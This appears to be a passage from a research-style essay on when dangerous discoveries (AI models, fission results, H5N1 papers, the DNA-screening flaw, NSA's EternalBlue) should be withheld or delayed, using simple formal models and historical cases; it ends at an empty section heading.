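Which attackers benefit depends on what the discoverer publishes. Easy-to-use attack code enables people with almost no skill. An insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had is valuable even to very capable attackers. The trained weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine how it behaves) mostly help people who couldn't afford to train it. A discoverer can therefore choose which groups to hold back by publishing some parts and withholding others.

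*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies this idea to the release of AI models. In its model, an actor who can't get the withheld AI looks for another way to get the capability, such as stealing the AI or using a foreign competitor's. Each kind of actor finds one at its own constant rate, λ, so the chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing today would raise the actor's chance of having the capability t years from now by the same amount.

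His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders spread across many organisations. Opportunists, such as minor criminals, hardly find substitutes at all, so a rate of zero is a fair approximation for them. After two years, these rates give:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute if the developer withholds | Gain in access if it publishes today |
|---|---|---|
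| Sophisticated adversaries | 85% | 15 points |
| Defenders | 75% | 25 points |
| Opportunists | about 0% | about 100 points |

Withholding the model reduces defenders' access more than that of their most capable adversaries, but it also keeps the model from nearly all the opportunists. Commey stresses that this result doesn't show that publishing is better, since that depends on how much damage the opportunists would do and how well defenders would use the model. The rates at which each group finds substitutes are also assumed. If defenders found them faster than the capable adversaries, the comparison between those two groups would reverse.

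People who debate openness often have different attackers in mind. Withholding can reasonably seem nearly pointless against foreign intelligence agencies but very effective against teenagers and small gangs. If both kinds of attacker could use a tool, whether to withhold it depends on which would do more harm.

### A test for delay

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Delay pays if

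(1 − r) × s × H > B + A

H is the harm that immediate publication would cause, and s is the share of that harm that defences built during the delay would prevent. The chance that an adversary finds or steals the result during the delay is r, which is unrelated to the research rate in Bostrom's model. B is the benefit the public loses by waiting, and A is the expected harm from the holder abusing its monopoly.

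Let H be 100 and B be 24. The table shows how much abuse the public could tolerate:

| Chance of rediscovery or theft (r) | Share of harm prevented (s) | Expected harm prevented | Delay pays if A is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 48 | 24 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 36 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 24 | 0 |

In the last two rows, delay only breaks even when the holder commits no abuse at all, so any abuse makes it a mistake.

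Under this test, a delay is worthwhile only if somebody can build a defence in time. If s is zero, the left-hand side is zero, however well the holder keeps the secret. The designer of a new nuclear weapon may still be right not to publish, because when no defence is coming, the alternative to publication is permanent secrecy, which may prevent the harm for as long as nobody else finds the design. Postponing harm can also be worth something, as Brodie thought it was with the Soviet bomb, but the test doesn't count it.

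Rediscovery and theft also have to be unlikely. The test assumes that if an adversary gets the result during the delay, the public suffers the whole harm anyway. The actual harm could be smaller, because some defences might be ready by then, or larger, because people who haven't heard of a danger don't take precautions. Researchers can sometimes estimate the chance of rediscovery from data, as they have tried to do for software flaws.

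The holder must also be constrained, so that A stays small. A university laboratory that has found a flaw in hospital equipment has little use for it. An intelligence agency could use it to spy, and courts or legislators would have to know about it to stop the agency from going too far. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued for openness partly because of what secrecy hides.

Holders are poor judges of whether this condition is met. Suppose r is 0.6 and A is 10. Delay then prevents 24 units of expected harm but causes the public 34 units of harm, so the holder should publish. But a government that regards its own spying as a benefit worth 10 would count 34 units gained and 24 lost, and would keep the secret. It can reach this answer honestly if it values its own operations more highly than the people they affect do.

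### Why a delay needs an end date

Waiting becomes less worthwhile over time. Defenders usually fix the easiest and most exposed systems early, while the chance of rediscovery and the costs of secrecy keep growing. Suppose that adversaries have a 5 per cent chance of finding the result each month, and that B and A together cost 4 units a month:

| Length of delay | Share of harm prevented (s) | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Net gain |
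|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.30 | 28.5 | 4 | 24.5 |
| 3 months | 0.60 | 51.4 | 12 | 39.4 |
| 6 months | 0.75 | 55.1 | 24 | 31.1 |
| 12 months | 0.80 | 43.2 | 48 | −4.8 |

Of these four choices, a three-month delay is the best. A one-year delay is worse than publishing immediately, although defenders are better prepared by then than at any earlier point.

A deadline can also make defenders work faster. Landolt and colleagues describe earlier research on software flaws showing that a deadline works better than immediate publication or indefinite secrecy, because it gives the software's maker time to write a patch and a reason to hurry. The maker has less reason to finish if the discoverer will wait as long as the maker asks. In practice, 90 days became the norm, with a possible extension of 30.

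The delay must also be long enough for defenders to use it. If we treat the defenders' work as finishing at a constant rate, μ, we can calculate the chance that they finish before an adversary gets a substitute and before publication. For a delay of length τ, it is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders need three months on average and adversaries find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 a year. A three-month delay gives the defenders a 57 per cent chance of finishing first. A six-month delay raises it to 74 per cent, but an unlimited delay would raise it only to 81 per cent, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute before the defenders finish. If adversaries also needed only three months on average, an unlimited delay would give the defenders only a 50 per cent chance.

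Telling more defenders should increase s, but it also makes a leak more likely. If a discoverer tells 40 companies and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the result, there is a 33 per cent chance of at least one leak. Combined with an existing 20 per cent risk of rediscovery, this raises r to about 0.47. If s was 0.6 when the discoverer told hardly anyone, it has to rise to 0.9 for telling the 40 companies to prevent as much harm. That may be realistic for a flaw in software that those 40 companies run, but less so for one that a single company can fix for everybody.

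Landolt and colleagues apply the idea of telling defenders first to the release of whole AI models. In their game, a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and exploit it. If both sides get a better model at the same time, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete, and the defender can even end up worse off. Withholding the model from both doesn't give the defender a lead either. Giving the defender early access does, and it was the developer's best choice across the range of capabilities they tried.

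A panel of language models estimated how good AI would be at each step, so those capabilities are not direct measurements. The game also has no equivalent of A, because the developer causes no harm itself and the selected defender only defends. Real defenders with early access may include governments that also attack.

### When several groups know the secret

A single discoverer can choose to delay publication, but if several groups have made the same discovery, the result stays secret only while all of them keep quiet.

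Suppose five groups have independently found a dangerous result, and publishing it would be a mistake. Each group thinks carefully but has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With ten groups it is about 11 per cent. The group most optimistic about publication effectively decides for everyone, even if most of the others judge correctly. Bostrom and his fellow philosophers Anders Sandberg and Thomas Douglas called this the unilateralist's curse.

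One remedy is for each group to be more reluctant to publish than its own judgement suggests. To restore an 80 per cent chance that none of the five publishes, each would have to reduce its chance of publishing to 4.4 per cent. A better remedy is to decide together, for example by majority vote. The groups would then wrongly publish only when at least three made the same mistake, about 6 per cent of the time instead of 67 per cent.

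But the groups can vote only if they know about one another, and secrecy makes that difficult. Physicists had a similar problem in 1939, when some of them tried to agree to stay silent about fission. The calculation also assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same evidence and consult the same advisers, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and adding groups will matter less.

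The same arithmetic can produce too much secrecy. If any one of five agencies can block a publication that would do good, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly doing so, the publication will be blocked 67 per cent of the time.

A group may also decide that restraint is pointless because somebody else will publish. This is a reasonable thought in the example, where each group faces a 59 per cent chance that at least one of the other four will publish. But if all five reason this way, publication becomes certain. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this consideration out and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for a journal or professional body setting a rule. It is less convincing for a lone discoverer with strong evidence that a rival will publish next week, because a delay would gain defenders only a few days.

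### Announcing a capability without explaining it

A holder can also tell its rivals how advanced it is without telling them how to catch up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether this makes a race safer.

In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a given level of research capability and chooses how much to invest in safety. Safety reduces the chance that the winner causes a disaster but subtracts from performance in the race. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both states, and losing to a rival that succeeds safely is worth 1 − η, where η measures how hostile the states are.

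The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead in performance affects a state's chance of winning, which is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead)). With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6, and 98 per cent if m is 20.

Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the follower has little hope and the leader can afford to be careful. If they learn they are close, they cut corners on safety, since a small sacrifice could decide the race. This second effect is stronger when the race is very decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with η at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

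The most extreme case shows why. If even the slightest lead guarantees victory and both states know the gap in capability between them, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster is that gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a gap of 0.09 gives the leader only a 10 per cent chance, a gap of 0.45 gives it 50 per cent, and a gap of 0.9 or more makes it completely safe.

Bostrom warned that openness about capabilities might make a race more dangerous, citing an earlier model in which the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the warning depends on this assumption, and that such openness tends to help when research involves a good deal of luck.

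They illustrate their findings with the Cold War. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States couldn't check this and raced to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Private information had made a large gap dangerous. Also in October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the Americans learned from it that they were narrowly behind. They hurried their own satellite programme and launched one about four months later. Both examples involve the same rivals at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, and they illustrate the model more than they test it.

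Publishing a method, unlike announcing a capability, also helps the follower catch up. In a very decisive race this could be the worst combination, since it narrows the gap and lets both sides know that the gap is narrow. The model also takes the amount of information as given, but a real leader would prefer to reveal a large lead and hide a small one, so its rivals could take silence as a sign that its lead is small.

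### When regulators impose a delay

Governments could require every AI developer to wait before releasing a new model. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that such a rule could make the released models less safe. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer-reviewed.

Qi models two companies whose AI systems get better and safer the longer they work on them. The company that releases first gets a larger share of the market, so each wants to release just before the other. In Qi's main example, where the first company gets 70 per cent of the market, both release at time 0.38, although the best time for society would be 2.64.

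A regulator could make each company wait for a fixed period after announcing that its model is ready. The company couldn't improve the model during the wait, just as a drug company can't reformulate a drug under review. Qi concludes that the companies would announce earlier by the length of the wait. A wait of 0.19 would leave the release date at 0.38, but the companies would stop work at 0.19, and the quality of their models would fall from 32 to 17 per cent of the maximum.

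The preprint's own algebra doesn't seem to support this. The wait reduces the expected profits of the leader and the follower by the same proportion, so it cancels out of the comparison that determines when they announce. Both companies should then announce at 0.38, as before, and release the same models 0.19 later. The delay wouldn't make the models better or worse.

Companies might still rush to announce for other reasons, for example if customers sign contracts with whoever announces first. Qi says the result requires strong competition, a freeze on improvements during the wait, and a first-mover advantage that comes from announcing instead of releasing. If companies can keep improving their models while they wait, a delay makes the released models better. He prefers a minimum standard of quality, which a company can't satisfy by announcing early.

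The model also assumes that a more developed AI is always less harmful and a perfect one does no harm at all. This is reasonable for accidents and errors, but wrong for an AI whose skill at attacking computers is the danger, because further development could improve that skill. The model also leaves out defenders who could use the waiting period to repair their systems, so we can't use it to judge whether giving them that time would justify a delay.

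## What happened when scientists held back dangerous results?

Delay makes most sense when somebody can use the time to build a defence. The physicists who tried to keep nuclear fission research secret in 1939 wanted to stop Nazi Germany from being the first to build an atomic bomb, but they had no prospect of a defence against one.

### The first attempt, 1939

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to think that if a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, those could break up other atoms in a chain reaction of enormous power. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and suspected him of wanting to make money.

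Szilard learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split. The danger depended on how many neutrons, if any, each split released. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" to the idea of keeping such work quiet. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, but his colleague Isidor Rabi pointed out that 10 per cent isn't remote if you may die of it.

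On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, particularly in the hands of certain governments, and that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He didn't ask Joliot to do anything yet, but said he would cable if the scientists in New York agreed on a plan. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission experiments but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

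The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then argued for withholding the papers. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view and arranged for the journal to delay publication.

When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that if Columbia withheld its results, Joliot would have to do the same, because otherwise the Americans could read his results without sharing their own.

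The promised cable, signed by Halban's friend Victor Weisskopf, finally went out on 31 March. Under the plan, authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals wouldn't print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also went along with the plan, though he doubted it could keep anything important from military experts.

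Joliot's group refused. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. The group also thought that industrial power was much closer than a bomb, and that they might not get money to develop that power if others published first. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Even if everyone did, copies of the papers would probably reach Germany. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the main result. Szilard explained the error by cable, but on 7 April Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

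Secrecy also ended at Columbia, where George Pegram, the head of the physics department, had to decide whether to publish. He chose to publish, partly because Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew the results, and Rabi concluded that they had leaked. In fact, Szilard had told the physicist about them and sworn him to secrecy.

Joliot's group decided for everyone, which was a clear case of the unilateralist's curse. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the War Office.

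Weart calls this outcome a disaster, but the secret might not have lasted long anyway. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens found in *Nuclear Fission* (1986) that it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer, although physicists generally assumed that the next generation would build it. Publication also helped start the British research, which later prompted the Americans to act. Byers, in *Fermi and Szilard* (2002), dates the joint bomb project to late 1941, after American physicists learned of a memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Britain.

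### The physicists censor themselves, 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to organise secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists extra, since they would be giving up the papers their careers depended on. In April 1940 an admiral told him the scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

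Szilard had already started holding back his own work. In February he finished a paper whose calculations showed that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and he asked the *Physical Review* not to print it until further notice. He also used the paper to pressure the government. Albert Einstein wrote a letter warning that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up, and an intermediary followed up with the President. The uranium committee soon met again.

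That spring Szilard persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold his doctoral thesis. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which would determine whether graphite, a form of carbon, could be used in a reactor. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. This was plutonium, which the United States later used in the bomb it dropped on Nagasaki. Turner agreed to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by two Berkeley physicists who had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They hadn't seen the connection with fission.

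The letter brought protests from as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a proper system. Breit sat on a National Research Council committee, and he asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission. His group circulated the papers by post, let the harmless ones through and withheld the rest. He told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research.

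Breit had several advantages over Szilard. He wrote on behalf of a respected institution, and he needed editors in only one country to agree. France was also collapsing as he wrote. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

### Did the secrecy mislead Germany?

The strongest claim for the physicists' secrecy concerns Fermi's unpublished measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The Germans considered graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. Weart writes that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They dropped graphite and never got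 enough heavy water. *Piles of piles* (2020) also attributes the decision to a mistaken measurement by the German physicist Walther Bothe.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reanalysed the wartime data in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* and reached a different conclusion. In January 1941 Bothe measured how far neutrons travelled through a sphere of the best German graphite. From this he calculated that the graphite's absorption, a measure of how readily an atom captures a neutron, was 9.2 millibarns. He then burned some graphite to see how much of the absorption came from impurities left in the ash. He subtracted 1.7 for the ash, which left 7.5 for the carbon itself, with an error of about 1. A colleague had calculated that a reactor couldn't work above 7.8.

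The subtraction was misleading because the graphite contained boron, a strong neutron absorber, and much of the boron escaped during the burning. Nobody fully understood this until the 1950s. Fermi had done almost the same experiment about two weeks earlier, and his ash had also lost boron. Both sides also used an inaccurate figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made their absorption figures about a fifth too high.

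Park and colleagues corrected the wartime measurements:

| Graphite | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| German, from Siemens | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| American, an ordinary grade | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| American, from a purer raw material | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| American, the final reactor grade | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon, for comparison | – | 3.2 |

Impurities in the German graphite absorbed about five times as many neutrons as those in the final American grade (4.5 millibarns compared with 0.9). The Americans succeeded largely because they had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and a government that could commandeer a manufacturer's output. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of other coke for making steel.

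In 1940 Fermi put the neutron absorption cross-section of pure carbon at 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern figure, though Park and colleagues think he reached it by mistake. If Bothe had seen that number, he would probably have realised that an impurity in his graphite was absorbing neutrons. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the impurity as boron in the spring of 1941. The German army's review of February 1942 accepted that the sample had been impure but still ruled out graphite, because making anything purer seemed practically impossible.

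The secrecy probably delayed Germany's discovery of the impurities in its graphite by a year at most. That year could have mattered, since Germany was under less strain in 1940 than in 1942, and a Siemens manager claimed after the war that his firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. But the Americans planned on 250 tons for their first reactor. Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report*, she concluded that they probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons.

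Secrecy about plutonium had a similar weakness. By August 1941 Fritz Houtermans, a physicist working in Germany, had written a paper on a reactor that could produce it. *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (2024) includes the recollection that he worked entirely from published research, mainly a 1940 paper by two Soviet physicists. He couldn't be sure that the reactor would work or that plutonium would undergo fission, and the American papers would at least have confirmed the fission. But no competent physicist read his paper until 1944. The German project didn't use an idea it already had, so it might not have made much use of Turner's paper either.

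### What the missing papers gave away

The physicists kept their results secret, but readers abroad could see that the papers had stopped. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover a new form of fission in 1940, was in military service when he noticed that American journals no longer printed anything new on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred that there was a secret project, according to a New York Review of Books review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet nuclear research, which had stopped when Germany invaded.

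In September 1942 the Soviet government ordered its scientists to resume work on uranium and report on whether a bomb was possible (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). Flerov's letter to Stalin may have had nothing to do with the order, since it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it (Nuclear Museum, *Georgy Flerov*). Soviet spies had also obtained a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, which was much better evidence than the gap in the journals that Flerov had noticed.

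Flerov's reasoning was still sound, and any well-informed reader could have followed it. The censorship was meant to protect the details, but it risked revealing a weapon's existence, which Brodie considered the more important secret. Letting harmless papers through didn't solve the problem, perhaps because a reader who knew the field would notice that its leading names were missing. A smaller secret is easier to hide this way, because a journal that holds back a single paper nobody is expecting leaves no gap to notice.

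### From voluntary silence to a weapons programme

The physicists started the secrecy themselves but soon lost control of it. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (Esposito, 2008) quotes Fermi's recollection that secrecy became compulsory once the government took an interest in the bomb. The results the physicists had kept from Hitler then helped the United States build the weapon. By the time it was nearly ready, Szilard and Fermi disagreed about whether to use it, but the decision belonged to the government. The government later tried, without much success, to use its monopoly on the bomb as leverage.

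APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes how the voluntary part of the secrecy ended. The discoverers of plutonium had submitted their papers in January and March 1941. In March 1946 John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, prepared to print them with other withheld work, 18 items in all. Although the authors had withheld them voluntarily, he wasn't sure whose permission he needed. Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, agreed that further delay would only harm research, but he worried about "spy scare hysteria" and wanted to check every possible way. Richard Tolman, who had recently led the bomb project's declassification committee, answered that Tate had no legal duty to consult anyone but that asking the army would be prudent.

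The plutonium papers appeared in April 1946, more than five years after the first one reached the journal. The Smyth Report had discussed plutonium eight months before the papers appeared.

### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, showed that H5N1 bird flu could change to spread through the air between mammals. Both used ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though doctors had probably missed many mild cases. It rarely passed between people, and some virologists believed it could never spread easily among them. The two groups wanted to show that this belief was too optimistic and to tell health agencies which changes to look for in birds.

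Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The United States government, which had funded the research, asked an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to review both papers. On 20 December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The recommendation wasn't binding. The editors held the papers but wanted the government to find a way to give the full versions to scientists who needed them.

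The government never found a way to share the results privately. Officials would have had to decide which of the world's influenza researchers to trust, and export controls and freedom-of-information law both complicated the task. Countries where the virus was spreading had also supplied samples for years and expected to share in the results. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly influenza specialists and including both lead researchers. They favoured publishing the papers in full after a further delay.

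On 30 March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Members had heard new evidence that the details would help with surveillance, and Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets infected through the air did not die. The board concluded that the revised papers wouldn't immediately enable misuse. The government had also issued a policy for overseeing such research the day before the vote. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce this result.

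*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, and *Science* published his in June.

Meanwhile, in January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in this line of experiments to give governments time to discuss the risks. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. It reduced the risk of a virus escaping from the laboratory that made it, which redacting a paper can't do.

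Nobody developed a new vaccine or drug because of the delay. Some countries already had stocks of H5N1 vaccine, and a few months was too short to do much more. The time went mainly into writing rules for research, which may have made later experiments safer but gave the public no protection against anyone who copied these experiments. The rules didn't settle the argument either, and in October 2014 the American government began a three-year pause in funding similar work.

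No known outbreak has come from either paper. That is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because few people have both the skill and the wish to misuse such work. The delay ended mainly because the board changed its view of the danger and because the compromise of sharing details with selected scientists proved unworkable.

### The DNA-screening flaw of 2023 to 2025

Companies that make DNA to order usually use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, such as genes for toxins, and flag close matches for a person to examine. In October 2023 researchers at Microsoft, including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software didn't reliably recognise.

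The researchers treated the problem as a security team would treat a zero-day. They confidentially told government officials, DNA suppliers and the makers of screening software, and worked with them to test the software and write patches. They described the problem and the response in a preprint in December 2024, about 14 months after the discovery. The full paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, two years after the discovery.

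The patched software caught on average about 97 per cent of the altered sequences that the researchers judged most likely to keep their harmful function. The researchers ran all their tests on computers and had to predict which altered proteins would work, so the figure doesn't show how many real attacks the patches would stop. The patches also do nothing about suppliers that don't screen their orders.

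*Science* agreed to publish the paper without the most sensitive data and code. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds them and decides who may see them. Applicants have to say who they are and what they want the material for, and the conditions are stricter for more dangerous material. The influenza board had wanted a similar arrangement in 2011, but nobody could provide it.

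Two years is much longer than the 90 days that became usual for software flaws. The first 14 months seem easier to justify, because the suppliers needed some of that time to develop and install the patches. Anyone with the right skills might have found the weakness in that time, since the AI tools involved were publicly available.

### Who was let in, and what they did with the time

The three delays differed most in what the people who knew the secret could do with it:

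| Case | Length of delay | Who had the details | What the time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium papers | 63 months | Physicists, then the wartime bomb project | An American bomb |
| Influenza papers | About 5 to 6 months after the board's request | The two laboratories, journals, advisers and officials | Rules for research and a pause in experiments |
| DNA screening | 14 months to the preprint, 24 to the full paper | Microsoft, suppliers, software makers and officials | Patched screening software |

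Of the three, only the DNA case clearly passes the test for delay, because the companies that learned the secret could repair the weakness themselves and had little to gain from leaving it open. The fission physicists' secrecy fails it because no defence against the bomb was coming. The best argument for their secrecy is that Hitler might otherwise have got a bomb first, a reasonable fear in 1940 even though his project turned out to be far behind. The secrecy was then useful to a government that wanted to build the weapon.

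The influenza delay carried much less risk of abuse, because neither laboratory could have gained power over anyone by keeping its methods secret. But the delay also kept the details from many of the scientists best placed to use them to protect people, including those tracking the virus in the countries where it was killing people.

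## Do governments disclose the software flaws they find, or keep them?

Governments do both, and they seldom say how often. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft, which will fix it for everybody, or say nothing and use it to break into foreign computers. Unlike the companies that patched the DNA-screening software, the agency may therefore have a lot to gain from leaving the flaw unfixed.

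An agency that keeps a zero-day secret has a small-scale first-mover advantage, which lasts until somebody else finds the flaw or the software's maker fixes it, sometimes by accident while rewriting the code. But the agency's own citizens usually run the same software. An unfixed flaw in Windows leaves American hospitals as exposed as foreign ministries, whereas storing an atomic bomb didn't make American cities easier to bomb.

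### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own networks. It wrote an attack program, EternalBlue, that could take over a computer through a flaw in Windows network file sharing, without anyone clicking on anything. Former NSA employees told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and one compared it to "fishing with dynamite". Officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft, but they kept it secret.

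In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published one of the stolen tools, EternalBlue, on 14 April.

On 12 May attackers used EternalBlue to launch WannaCry, a program that spread by itself between computers, locked people's files and demanded payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts and forced them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June a second program, NotPetya, combined EternalBlue with stolen passwords and spread from Ukraine around the world. The White House blamed the Russian military and estimated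 the damage at about $10 billion.

The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, so the victims' failure to install it was also a cause. But if the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, most of those computers would probably have had the patch for years. The late warning still helped a great deal, since without it the Shadow Brokers would have published an attack for which no patch existed.

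### Why two rivals may both stockpile

*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models the choice between disclosing a flaw and stockpiling it as a game between two hostile states. If a state that finds a flaw discloses it, the software's maker fixes it at once and both states score 0. If it stockpiles the flaw, the other state may find it too and face the same choice. Neither state knows whether it was the first to find the flaw.

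If only one state ends up with the flaw, it gets 1 − δ and the other gets −1 − δ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 for the harm that each country's public suffers from crime and general insecurity while the flaw stays open. If both stockpile the same flaw, their military advantages cancel and each gets −δ.

For two evenly matched states, each with a 50 per cent chance of rediscovering what the other has found, the formulas give these expected payoffs to one of them:

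| What the state and its rival do | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both disclose | 0 | 0 |
| The state stockpiles, the rival discloses | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| The state discloses, the rival stockpiles | −0.30 | −0.375 |
| Both stockpile | −0.20 | −0.50 |

When δ is 0.2, each state does better by stockpiling, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stockpile and lose 0.2 each, although both would have been better off disclosing. When δ is 0.5, a state does better by disclosing if its rival stockpiles, so one discloses and the other stockpiles. The outcome changes at a δ of one third.

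An outcome in which both states disclose is stable only if δ is 1. A state whose rival always discloses takes no military risk by stockpiling, because the worst that can happen is that the rival also finds the flaw and gets it fixed. If one state is much better at finding flaws, the weaker one switches to disclosure first, but this does little for public safety because the weaker state seldom has a flaw to disclose.

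In a second version, states attack with the flaws they keep, and if both have the same flaw, the one that attacks first wins. Evenly matched states then both choose to attack. A state that is more likely to strike first always keeps the flaws it finds and uses them to attack, however skilled its rival is. A state that is very slow to attack may disclose flaws even if it is somewhat better than its rival at finding them.

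The model assumes that the two states use the same software, that a state can't fix a flaw and still attack with it, and that both have a decent chance of finding it. The first assumption was reasonable at the time. Friedman, Moore and Procaccia's version of the paper for policymakers, *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield*, says that about 90 per cent of internet users ran Windows. The model also treats each flaw as a single contest and leaves out retaliation, so it can't show whether two states could learn to trust each other. And δ is the same whether or not a criminal ever finds the flaw, which seems wrong.

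### Fixing a weakness without revealing it

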